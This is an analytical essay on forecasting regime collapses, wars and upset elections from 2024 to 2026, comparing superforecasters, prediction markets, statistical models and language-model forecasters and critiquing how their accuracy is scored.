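Between August 2024 and October 2025, crowds, mutinous soldiers or a collapsing army brought down the governments of Bangladesh, Syria, Nepal and Madagascar. Iran's government survived mass protests in January 2026. Dated forecasts are easiest to find for Syria and Iran.

For more than a decade, the correct forecast was that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power. In 2011, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters asked whether he would still be president at the end of January 2012. Good Judgment Open's *Will Bashar al-Assad cease to be president of Syria* (2019) asked the same about 2019, and the crowd's final forecast was a 3% chance that he would go. The question attracted 2,504 people but only 3,283 forecasts, so at least two-thirds of them forecast once and never updated. A crowd like that will be slow to react if something changes partway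 through the year.

Forecasting a low probability every year was still a decent strategy. A forecaster who gave Assad's departure a 3% chance in each of the fourteen years from 2011 to 2024 would have a better average Brier score than one who gave it 15% (0.068 against 0.073), and a better log score (0.279 against 0.286), even counting the year he fell. Both would have failed in the last two weeks before his fall, when they needed to abandon the yearly number.

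Professional risk analysts did no better in 2024. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* says that year's list was "dead-on" about the spread of war in the Middle East, but that "no one foresaw the fall of Bashar Assad". The same regional war had weakened Hezbollah, one of Assad's main protectors, but the analysts who predicted the war did not foresee its effect on Syria.

The Polymarket contract, which stood at 4.8 cents after most of Aleppo had fallen, opened on 17 November, according to Struct, ten days before the offensive began. Wolinsky, who recommended the bet on 29 November, thought a fair price was 20 to 30 cents. He didn't use a model, but reasoned from the history of civil wars, where an army that suddenly starts winning often keeps winning, and from Hezbollah's inability to send fighters across the border. In effect, he used collapsing fronts as his reference class,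 while the market price still seemed to reflect the years when Syria's front lines barely moved. His success shows that some of the relevant information was public nine days before Assad fell, but it isn't proof that the method generally works, because people who made similar bets and lost are less likely to write about them.

In the last days, the 29 forecasters on the Metaculus question gave Assad a combined 70% chance of staying in power, but their individual forecasts varied considerably. The middle half ranged from 50% to 82%, so roughly a quarter of the forecasters thought he was at least as likely to go as to stay. The question was also open to bots, and the combined figure doesn't separate them from people, so we can't use it to determine whether the bots' forecasts reflected the danger sooner.

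An earlier forecast for Iran was also low. Good Judgment Open's *Before 3 October 2025, will Masoud Pezeshkian either flee Iran* (2025) opened in June 2025, during Israel's attacks, and asked whether Iran's president would flee or lose office by October. The crowd's final forecast was 1%. A final forecast like this is not very informative, because by the last day there is almost no time left for the event to happen. A forecast from the first week would be much more useful.

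By January 2026 Iranians were protesting over a currency collapse and soaring prices. In RAND's *Protests in Iran* (2026), the researcher Michelle Grisé said the protests had spread faster than earlier ones and drawn in a broader public. She put more weight on the regime's weakness abroad, after the United States and Israel had damaged its military and its network of allied militias. The government responded violently, and a RAND newsletter that month gave an estimate of 3,000 protesters and nearly 150 government personnel killed.

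Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that during the protests in Iran, a prediction market gave Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei a 20% chance of being out of power by the end of January. Several thousand people had put $6 million into the market. Scott Alexander found the number useful because he couldn't tell from the news coverage how likely the protests were to succeed.

Khamenei was still in power at the end of January. He died on 28 February, the day that American and Israeli strikes on Iran began. A 20% forecast that he would lose power would have had a Brier score of 0.04 on a contract that ended in January and 0.64 on one that ran to the end of March. These scores are weak evidence of whether traders had judged the protests correctly, because a foreign attack removed Khamenei and the regime outlived him.

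### Questions that come too late

It is uncertain whether any forecasting site had posted a question about the governments of Bangladesh, Nepal or Madagascar before they were in trouble. The dates show how early someone would have had to write one.

| Country | Start of the protests or offensive | Government falls | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 35 |
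| Syria | 27 November 2024 | 8 December 2024 | 11 |
| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 1 |
| Madagascar | 25 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 19 |

Most forecasting sites write a question when a subject is in the news. That could have been early enough in Bangladesh, where students protested against job quotas for more than a month before Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled. In Nepal, a question written on the first day of mass protests would have been open for only one day.

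In Syria, forecasting sites had eleven days, and their questions still came late. After Aleppo fell, a user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site proposed *Will Bashir Assad still be internationally recognized as President of Syria*, with an end date two years away. Metaculus opened a question with three of the eleven days left. The timing was similar before the American attack on Iran in 2025. Israel began its strikes on 12 June, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) opened on 18 June. It resolved on 23 June, so its 90 forecasters had five days.

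Late questions make forecasters look better than they are. Forecasters are scored only on questions that someone asks, so a site's average score can be excellent even if its crowd misses most of the world's revolts. A question's existence also gives forecasters a clue. A forecaster asked whether Madagascar's president will still be in office at the end of October learns that somebody thinks he might not be, but a foreign ministry that wants warning has to think of asking about Madagascar without that clue.

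Covering every country with human forecasters would take a lot of work. Asking twice a year whether each of about 190 governments will fall would take about 380 questions a year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed, published 409 questions over seven seasons, on topics from geopolitics to technology.

Statistical models don't have this problem. VIEWS is weak at forecasting new conflicts, but it produces a forecast for every country every month, whether or not the country is in the news. Language models could do the same and read the local news as well. In a 2025 experiment covered below, researchers paid OpenAI $150 for a study that included about 600 monthly forecasts by GPT-4, or roughly 25 cents each. At that price, monthly forecasts for 190 countries would cost about $570 a year. This broad coverage is probably the most practical advantage machines have over people here,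 and it is useful even if they aren't more accurate, as long as they can pick out the ten countries a human analyst should look at.

Even a forecasting question written before a crisis may describe the wrong event. On 3 January 2026, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket's contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela defined an invasion as an offensive meant to take control of territory, so it resolved to no, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Anyone who had correctly expected a dramatic American attack and bet on it there lost money. On another contract, an anonymous trader bet $32,000 on Maduro's capture just before the secret operation. If the trader was an insider, the market briefly held information that no human or machine forecaster could have got from the newspapers.

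Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which RAND and Metaculus published together, offers a more deliberate way to choose questions. It starts with scenario planning, in which experts imagine several very different futures without saying how likely each is. They identify the forces that would drive each scenario and the early signs that it was happening. Then they turn the signs into questions with clear answers, keep the most informative ones, and give them to a crowd of forecasters. The experts revise the scenarios whenever the crowd's probabilities surprise them.

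In Nepal, for instance, a scenario about a youth revolt might have produced a question about whether the government would block social media by a certain date. When it did, forecasters would have had reason to raise their estimate of the chance of mass protests a few days before they started. Someone still has to imagine the revolt first, so some questions can still go unasked. But unlike ordinary question writing, the method makes experts spend time on futures that look unlikely.

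### RAND's 20% for Iran

RAND also completed an AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), in February 2026. It is unclear how closely ISF follows the published method. In May, The Economist asked RAND to use it to forecast whether a popular uprising was coming in Iran. ISF put the chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20%, which the magazine called higher than many experts would venture. The system had no classified intelligence, and RAND's staff had not done the checks on its inputs and outputs that they normally do for a government client. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, nevertheless described ISF as "the better crystal ball" that policymakers had been looking for.

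By the time of the forecast, the regime had survived what looked like its most dangerous moment. It chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new Supreme Leader on 8 March. RUSI, a British defence think tank, afterwards published a commentary arguing that consolidation had become the regime's only viable way to survive, and noting that there had been no immediate popular uprising. The regime was still in place in mid-June, when Polymarket traders gave it a 99% chance of lasting to the end of the month. Their contract, listed beside the Syrian one in Struct's *Assad out as President of Syria by March 31, 2025?*, had drawn $66.4 million in trades.

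The market's 1% and ISF's 20% are nearly compatible because they cover different periods. If a 20% risk is spread evenly over the seven and a half months from mid-May to the end of December, about 1.7% falls in the last 18 days of June, the period the market covered, so the traders' estimate of the risk in Iran may have matched ISF's.

ISF's forecast runs until 31 December, but one outcome isn't enough to judge how well the system forecasts. To show whether Vassalo's confidence is justified, RAND would have to publish forecasts for dozens of governments on the same date, including the ones that seem safe.

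### Language models before a war

Warnings from forecasting systems often become public only after the event. When the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, mutinied in June 2023, the team behind Conflict Forecast, the project that grew out of Mueller and Rauh's work, looked back at its data. It had noticed a surge of talk about military activity in the Russian media in April. One of the researchers told The National (*Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?*, 2023) that this might have been a sign of the mutiny. But Russia was at war, and more talk about the military could just as well have come before an offensive, a new call-up or nothing at all. The signal would have counted as a warning only if it had pointed to a mutiny when it appeared in April.

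Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, put language models in a position much closer to a forecaster's. They tested the models on the war that began with the strikes on Iran in February 2026, after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised what happened. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and, for each one, gave the models only news articles published before it. The number of articles rose from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last, and they were cut to fit what a model can read at once. The researchers then asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and five open ones about where the war was heading. The models had to explain their reasoning and give a probability.

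On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models generally judged that the situation had gone beyond ordinary threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American build-up had become "a trap of Trump's own making", because withdrawing such a large force without major concessions would look weak. The models disagreed more when Li and colleagues asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions and diplomacy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher probability than Claude did because Omani mediators had reported progress in the Geneva talks. The models answered each question separately, so a model could give conflicting answers, rating an attack likely in one and diplomacy likely in the next.

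The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 were also a misleading precedent. They had led to only a weak response, so a forecaster relying on that case would have expected another short, contained exchange. After the first strikes in 2026, several models produced arguments that this time was different because Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and had less reason to hold back. Over the whole week, though, the models' forecasts shifted from quick containment to a long war only as the news got worse. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors.

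This is some of the best evidence that recent models can anticipate an escalation, but it has a serious gap. The researchers chose the moments knowing that a war had broken out, and they included no crises in which an army massed and diplomats talked but no war followed. A model that predicted war in every crisis would score very well on this test. One of the three questions for 27 February also mentioned the announcement of "Operation Epic Fury", the name of the American operation, which is a large hint. Li and colleagues say that they didn't design the study as a forecasting benchmark and that they care more about the models' reasoning than about their scores.

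### Older models and the same answer every month

Two studies led by Poli Nemkova of the University of North Texas do include quiet months, but they tested much older models. The first, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on forecasts one month ahead for Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. The models had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace. They answered once from memory alone, and once with a summary of the past three months' news, measures of how hostile the coverage was, and weekly death counts.

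GPT-4's best result with these labels was in Sudan, where it was right in 75% of months from memory alone. It scored this by giving the same answer every month. Its average recall for Sudan, which is the share of each label's months that it identified, averaged over the four labels, is exactly 25%, and its average precision is exactly a quarter of its accuracy. Only a forecaster who always picks the most common label gets those numbers. Sudan had a coup in October 2021, and a civil war broke out there in April 2023.

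When given the news, GPT-4 started to vary its answers for Sudan. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 73%, but its average recall rose to 38%. It recognised the less common kinds of month better, an improvement that accuracy alone would not show. In Iran, accuracy fell from 47% to 34% while average recall rose from 16% to 23%. In Somalia, both measures fell.

The results for the other two countries are hard to trust. GPT-4's figures for Ethiopia are identical with and without the news, including the average error in the number of deaths. Its figures for Israel with the news match Llama 2's without it to four decimal places. Somebody probably copied columns into the wrong place. The study's claim that GPT-4 benefits consistently from outside information rests partly on the Israel figures.

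Nemkova's second study, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, used 660 test cases from 22 countries. In 132 of them violence escalated, meaning that deaths over the next 30 days exceeded 130% of their recent level. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed five escalations, four of them in Iran. Newspapers write a great deal about each violent event in these four countries. Israel had about 64 English-language articles per event, compared with 0.29 in Myanmar.

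In seven countries with little coverage, including Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan, Llama 3.3 predicted an escalation in all 210 cases. GPT-4o predicted one in about 145 of them, and 22% of those escalated. Picking cases at random would have done slightly better, because 25% of all 210 cases escalated.

The simple regression that caught all five escalations in the heavily covered countries raised 22 alarms. Belarus and Poland had no escalations, but even if every alarm was for one of the 60 cases in Iran and Israel, alarms placed at random among those cases would have had only about a 0.5% chance of catching all five. The regression's success there probably wasn't just luck. It was much less impressive in the little-covered countries, where only 29% of the cases it flagged escalated.

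The regression also had data that the language models lacked, namely the deaths, the number of violent events and their trend over the previous month. GPT-4o and Llama got only the country's name and the dates. In that version, the study measured what the models associated with each country. A model that associates Poland with peace and Somalia with violence will answer no for Poland and yes for Somalia, but it has no data to distinguish a calm month from a dangerous one.

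In a second version, the models also received the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. GPT-4o then caught three of the four Iranian escalations, but still missed the one in Israel and raised 24 false alarms across the four heavily covered countries. Over all 660 cases, its F1 score fell from 0.333 without the counts to 0.168 with them, compared with 0.402 for the regression. Nemkova concludes that giving a model more evidence when it answers cannot fix the problem, but the experiment is too narrow to support that claim. Three monthly totals are very different from the articles that a modern system would look up, and the study did not test retrieval or models trained to reason at length. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024. The best evidence about newer models, from Li and colleagues, at least suggests that their forecasts respond to what is happening that week.

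### Direct comparisons

There is very little evidence on whether people or machines are better at forecasting revolts, coups and escalations. The human forecasts for Ukraine and Syria have no separate machine forecasts to compare them with. Li and colleagues gave their questions to language models, and Nemkova compared language models with statistical rules. ISF and the Polymarket traders both gave probabilities for the Iranian regime, but for different periods.

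In isolated cases, a language model and a prediction market have forecast the same event. On 1 June 2026, a hobby site that compares the two posted a question on whether Iran would close its airspace by the end of the month. According to *Round o8pBdIS7* (2026), the market stood at 21%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, forecast 5%. The model's rationale was that Iran had rarely closed its airspace outside acute military confrontations and that there were no credible reports of plans to do so. Iran did close it, which gave the model a Brier score of 0.90 and the market 0.62.

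This result is only weak evidence that DeepSeek V4 Flash relied too much on the base rate and that the crowd knew better. The crowd also thought a closure unlikely, and this was one model answering one question, not one of the specialised systems that compete with superforecasters. An event with a true 5% chance happens one time in twenty, so one could occur by chance in a round of twelve questions.

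## Upset elections

Elections should be easier to forecast than revolts. Forecasters know the date in advance, so they don't have to think of the question before the event. Pollsters ask people how they will vote, and a secret ballot gives most of them less reason to hide their views than Kuran's East Germans had. Surprises are also much more common. The political scientist Gary King estimates that members of the US House of Representatives from the president's party have about a 20% chance of losing their seats in a midterm election, whereas coup attempts occur in about 4% of country-years.

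Hundreds of election results in one night should give forecasters a quick test of their probabilities, but it is a weaker test than the number of races suggests because upsets tend to occur in clusters.

### From a poll lead to a probability

Suppose the final polls have one candidate three points ahead. The other candidate's chance depends on how often polls are wrong by more than three points in that direction. If polling errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the trailing candidate wins with probability

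$$\Phi\left(-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $L$ is the lead, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If $\sigma$ is 4 points, the trailing candidate has about a 23% chance. If it is 2.5 points, the chance is about 12%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on everything in the polls and still give odds that differ by a factor of two.

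A poll's margin of error is a poor guide to $\sigma$ because it covers only chance differences in who was sampled. Polls also go wrong when some kinds of people refuse to answer, or when pollsters misjudge who will turn out. In one analysis of 2016 survey data, only 64% of the people who said they would definitely vote had a confirmed record of voting (Stevenson, 2026, *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong*).

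These mistakes usually affect many places at once. A pollster who reaches too few factory workers in Michigan will probably reach too few in Wisconsin as well. Suppose a candidate trails by three points in three states, needs all three to win, and has a 23% chance in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of winning all three is $0.23^3$, or about 1%. If the errors are identical in all three states, it is 23%, because a candidate who wins one wins them all. Real errors are partly shared, so the chance is between these two figures. If half of the variance in the errors is common to the three states, it is about 6%.

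### Brexit and Trump

Donald Trump's victory in 2016 depended on three such states. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast had Hillary Clinton ahead by about four or five points in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but she lost each by less than a point. Without them Trump would have had 260 electoral votes, ten short of a majority. With a four-point Clinton lead in each state and a $\sigma$ of 4, Trump's chance of winning all three would have been 0.4% if the errors were independent and 16% if the error was the same in every state.

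Published forecasts of Trump's chance of winning the 2016 election varied widely. FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%, the New York Times 15%, the Huffington Post about 2%, and the Princeton Election Consortium less than 1%. Betting odds mostly implied a chance between 10% and 20%. The forecasters used nearly the same polls, but those who gave Trump the lowest chances assumed that the polls could not all be wrong by much in the same direction. FiveThirtyEight allowed for a larger shared error and treated the unusually high number of undecided voters as a reason for doubt.

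One election can't show that 29% was the right probability. It is stronger evidence against the lowest forecasts, since something with a probability below 1% should hardly ever happen. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) argues that people want predictions that are unlikely to be wrong, and that only very small probabilities can support such a prediction. By that standard, the Princeton forecast wrongly predicted a Clinton victory, while FiveThirtyEight did not predict one.

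*Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) measures accuracy by counting correctly called states, which would have hidden FiveThirtyEight's failure to favour the election's winner. FiveThirtyEight's favourites lost in only five states, so it still called 90% of the states correctly.

The Brexit referendum a few months earlier was a single national vote, so correlation between states can't explain why the result was a surprise. The final polls gave Remain a small average lead, and Leave won by just under four points. If Remain's lead was one point and $\sigma$ was 4, Leave would have had about a 40% chance. Bettors gave it only about 25% on the eve of the vote, and less on the day itself. Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave Leave about 25%, and they too expected Clinton to win.

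Forecasters who gave Brexit less than a 40% chance must have relied on more than the polls. Many expected undecided voters to choose the status quo at the last moment, as they seemed to have done in Scotland's independence referendum two years earlier. Such referendums were a reasonable reference class, but there had been very few of them.

### Surprises that happen almost every year

In *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) studied how often standard statistical models rule out election results that then occur, using US House elections from 1954 to 2020. The standard model estimates each district's vote from its last result, whether the incumbent is running, and a few other facts. It treats the remaining variation as independent errors that follow a bell curve.

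The researchers used the model to calculate a range for each of 10,778 races that should contain the result 99.99% of the time. They fitted the model without data from the election they were forecasting. About one result should have fallen outside its range, but 61 did, including 12 in 1958.

Some of these surprises were local. In 2006 Tom DeLay, the Republican House leader, resigned after an indictment, too late for the party to put another name on the ballot in his Texas district. DeLay had regularly won the district by 35 points or more, but a Democrat beat the Republican write-in candidate by more than eight points. Nobody could have put that scandal into the model in advance, but similar scandals happen in most election years.

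The model did even worse at forecasting the country as a whole. Ebanks and colleagues used it to forecast the vote in the median House seat, which shows roughly which party will control the chamber. The forecast range should have contained the result 95% of the time, but the result fell outside it in 20 of 27 elections. Independent errors mostly cancel out when averaged over many districts. If each of 435 districts has an independent error of 5 points, the error in their average is only about a quarter of a point, so the national result looks almost certain. But a 3-point swing that affects every district moves the average by the full 3 points.

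Their own model adds a random national swing to every district's forecast. It also replaces the bell curve with one that has fatter tails, which gives extreme results a higher probability. A result four standard deviations from the forecast occurs about once in 16,000 races under a bell curve, but about once in 370 under the least fat-tailed curve they estimated. Only one of the 10,778 results fell outside the new model's 99.99% range, and all 27 results for the median seat fell inside its 95% range. The ranges were about 1.4 times as wide as before for a single district but five times as wide for national results, so the largest correction came from allowing for errors shared across districts.

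Ebanks and colleagues designed this model after seeing how the old one had failed, so a new election is a better test than past ones. They published forecasts for every House and Senate seat in 2026 on a public site, *ElectIt*. They note there that if the model makes no mistakes, its probabilities were too cautious. They promised to evaluate the forecasts once all the races are decided.

Forecasters can also overstate uncertainty. Critics of FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model found that Joe Biden won Alabama by ten points in some of its simulated elections. They also thought the model linked the states' results too weakly. In the simulations where Biden lost California, one of the safest Democratic states, he still won the presidency about half the time.

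### Upsets from 2024 to 2026

The definition of an upset election as one won by a side with less than a 25% chance is precise only when there is a consensus on each side's chances. Polls and markets often disagreed about the elections in the table.

| Election | Winner | Polls | Odds for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, first round for president, November 2024 | Călin Georgescu | Mostly single digits | Very low on the polls |
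| New York City Democratic primary for mayor, June 2025 | Zohran Mamdani | Mostly behind | Low in spring, near even at the end |
| Texas Democratic primary for Senate, March 2026 | James Talarico | Behind until the last days | Favourite for most of the race |
| Wisconsin Democratic primary for governor, August 2026 | David Crowley | Behind | 5% at most |
| Brazil, second round for president, October 2026 | Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva | About level | About 20% |

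In Romania, the polls themselves were wrong. Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had campaigned mainly on TikTok, came first in the first round with about 23% of the vote, though his support had been in single digits in most polls. Applying the formula above to those polls would have given him practically no chance. The Constitutional Court annulled the election before the second round.

New York counts as an upset under the 25% rule if we use the odds from May, but narrowly misses if we use those from election day. Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, led nearly every poll, and for much of the spring traders gave Mamdani less than a 25% chance of winning. The day before the vote, Emerson College published a poll in which Mamdani overtook Cuomo once voters' second choices were counted, and the odds moved towards even.

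Prediction market traders did better than the polls in the Texas Democratic primary. *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race* (Lovinger, 2026) reports that Jasmine Crockett, who lost, led the polling average for nearly the whole campaign. Traders put her chances below 40% within a week of her entering the race in December and kept them there for much of the campaign. They were wrong about the Republican primary held the same day.

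Five months later, Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's primary on the eve of the vote, and Crowley won by less than a point. Grigera Naón (2026) writes in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that the markets had seemed almost infallible after calling every state correctly in the 2024 presidential election. That record was weaker evidence than fifty correct calls would suggest, because most states were never in doubt and the close ones all went to Trump. A trader who got the national swing right would have got nearly all the close states right too.

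Brazil's election resembled the Brexit vote. The day before the election, a Nexus poll had Flávio Bolsonaro one point ahead of President Lula, and a Datafolha poll two days earlier had found a tie. Traders nevertheless put Bolsonaro's chances at about 80%, according to *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发*, Zhang's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. With a $\sigma$ of 4, a one-point lead gives only a 60% chance of winning. To justify 80%, traders had to believe that Bolsonaro was more than three points ahead, but Lula won by four.

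Traders had reasons for that belief. Brazilians were used to the Bolsonaro family doing better than its polls. *巴西大选翻车后，预测市场还靠谱吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Bolsonaro had also led the first round by 47% to 45%, and that no candidate who trailed in a Brazilian first round had ever won the second. But few Brazilian presidential elections have gone to a second round, so that pattern was weak evidence that the trailing candidate would lose again.

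The market also lacked the people who knew most about the race, because Brazil had blocked access to Polymarket and Kalshi in April and nearly all the money came from abroad. Zhang reports that Bolsonaro's price rose from about 64% to 80% between the rounds on less than $32 million of trading on Polymarket, compared with $3.7 billion for the 2024 US presidential election. The result was an upset relative to market prices, although the polls had pointed to an ordinary close election.

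The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) makes a fair point in its title, since one upset priced at 20% proves little. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), counted Serbia with Brazil and Wisconsin among the year's big surprises. Such a list can't settle whether the prices were wrong, because it leaves out the favourites who won. The gap between Brazil's polls and its betting prices is better evidence, because people could see it before the vote.

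### The American midterms of November 2026

The Democrats won the House and gained nine Senate seats for a 56–44 majority. They won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, had rated as toss-ups. If those races had been independent coin flips, the chance of a Democratic sweep would have been 1 in 64.

New York Times/Siena polls had the Democrat ahead in all six races, by between 1 and 7 points, so the races were not really coin flips. Using those leads and a standard deviation of 4 points for polling error, a forecaster would have put the chance of a sweep at about 27% if the errors were independent and 60% if they were perfectly correlated. This calculation is slightly favourable to forecasters, because Times/Siena turned out to be the most accurate of the five polling organisations compared in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson,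 2026). It missed the margin by 2.1 points on average, while Emerson, in last place, missed by 7.15.

Every miss of more than five points in that comparison underestimated the Democrat. In Texas, YouGov's final poll had Talarico winning by four points, and he won by twelve. G. Elliott Morris, who co-founded the polling and forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, reviewed 373 polls of 88 contests across the country and found that they had underestimated Democrats by an average of 3.4 points. The usual error since 1998 has been about 2.8 points in one direction or the other. The 2026 error was therefore only a little larger than normal, but many forecasters had expected Republicans to beat their polls, as they had in recent elections.

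A national error of that size produces many upsets on the same night. *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Democrats won more than a dozen House seats where none of ten forecasters had them even slightly ahead. Competent forecasters can all miss that many races if errors are correlated across districts. Suppose the trailing party has a 10% chance in each of twenty districts. On average, two will produce an upset. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more upsets is about 1 in 140,000. If half of the variance is national, it is about 1 in 20. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, most years would then have few upsets and an occasional year would have a dozen.

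The biggest Senate upset was in Mississippi, where the Democrat Scott Colom beat Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by 4,669 votes out of 962,237. No Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1982. Decision Desk HQ, an election data company, had given Hyde-Smith a 91% chance of winning and projected a 14-point victory. But the only public poll in the final three weeks had her three points ahead.

A three-point lead in a single poll is very uncertain. With a $\sigma$ of 6 points, it would have left Colom with about a 31% chance. Decision Desk HQ's forecast was based only 11% on polls, with 25% from prediction markets and 64% from fundamentals, such as how a state has voted in the past. The model's uncertainty was wide, since a 14-point lead and a 91% chance imply a $\sigma$ of about 10 points. Its central estimate was the greater problem. Ignoring a lone poll in a state this Republican is usually sensible,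 but in this election the poll was closer to the result than the model was.

Colom complained that forecasters were "only a reflection of the past" and that their ratings had made it harder to raise money. If donors read a rating as proof that a race is lost, they can give less, which makes the forecast slightly more likely to come true. Hyde-Smith lost despite any such effect.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

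Most of the published scorecards for 2026 come from organisations that were also competing. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. Alaska was still undecided on 4 November, so the company gave two results. The superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.086 and Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat Mary Peltola won, or 0.108 and 0.130 if she lost. The Associated Press called the race for Peltola on 17 November (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026), so the first pair of scores applies.

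Good Judgment published enough of the individual odds to show where the lead came from.

| Race (all won by the Democrat) | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% |

These five races account for the whole gap, and Iowa alone for about 40% of it. Iowa was the only state where the superforecasters and traders favoured different candidates. If Josh Turek had lost there, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters were also earlier in Kansas, where they gave Adam Hamilton a 52% chance on 26 October, when traders gave him 38%. South Carolina just misses the definition of an upset, since both groups gave Annie Andrews slightly more than a 25% chance.

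In all five races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher probability than Polymarket did. The polls had underestimated Democrats nearly everywhere, so any forecaster slightly more optimistic about them would have scored better almost everywhere. The 16 races are therefore closer to one or two independent tests than to sixteen. If the polls had overestimated Democrats instead, Polymarket might well have scored better with the same forecasts.

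Mississippi doesn't seem to have been among the 16. Good Judgment treated Alaska as the only undecided race on 4 November, even though nobody called Mississippi until a week later. A comparison of forecasts for political breaks should include Mississippi because it was the largest break of the night.

FiftyPlusOne's scorecard has similar weaknesses. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that the site gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, the highest of any forecaster tracked, and so had the best Brier score, 0.0003. For the Senate it gave them 79%, compared with 82% from Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's site, 76% from Polymarket and even odds from The Economist. But when forecasters are scored on a single outcome, whoever gave that outcome the highest probability always gets the best score, so a forecast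 of 100% would have beaten them all. Only a forecaster who is certain and right every time can score 0, though Morris writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would.

The seat-level results are more informative because they cover many races. FiftyPlusOne ranked second to Silver Bulletin across six measures of accuracy, among eight forecasters and the prediction markets. From August onwards, its forecasts for individual Senate races scored better than Kalshi's on 94 of 95 days and better than Polymarket's on 92. But the forecasts barely changed from one day to the next and each day's were scored against the same results, so the 95 days are not separate tests.

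The New York Times, which had no forecast of its own in the contest, made a more independent comparison. It found that prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, but did better as election day approached and the polls went out of date, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, says the analysis shows that his site did best over the campaign as a whole, but accepts that the markets were better on individual races in the final days.

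The election site Call the Map invited readers to predict 489 races, and 31 of the 54 who entered beat the site's forecast. The average of the readers' predictions also beat it, according to provisional figures in Call the Map's *Prediction game results*. The readers were election enthusiasts, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would do, but it does show that statistical models don't always beat people at forecasting elections.

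### Language models and election forecasts

The most careful AI test of the same Senate races used language models as imitation voters. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the polling company Verasight wrote profiles of 1,000 imaginary people for each of 14 states, matching each group to the state's population and 2024 vote. It then asked a version of GPT-6 how likely each person was to vote for each candidate. The researchers finalized the answers five weeks before the election, so the model could not have read the results.

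| | GPT-6's imitation voters | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The imitation voters leaned towards Republicans even more than the polls did, and this larger lean accounted for about two-thirds of their extra squared error. They did worst on young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A method built on the last election will be poor at predicting the people most likely to make the next one different. Verasight sells surveys of real people and Morris co-wrote the report, so both have an interest in the answer. But they committed to the forecasts in advance, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

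Most earlier tests of this kind used elections that the model might have read about in training. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), simulated voters picked the winner in all three South Korean presidential elections tested but in neither of the two general elections. The simulated vote shares were closer to the real results in the general elections, with an average error of 4.9 points, compared with 7.5 in the presidential elections. A smaller error can still produce the wrong winner when the race is tight.

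A language-model forecaster, which reads the news and polls and gives a probability, is a different tool from imitation voters. There is only informal evidence on how such a forecaster would have done. In October 2026 the blogger Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecast (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). All ten correctly said that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without that material, six of them said that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

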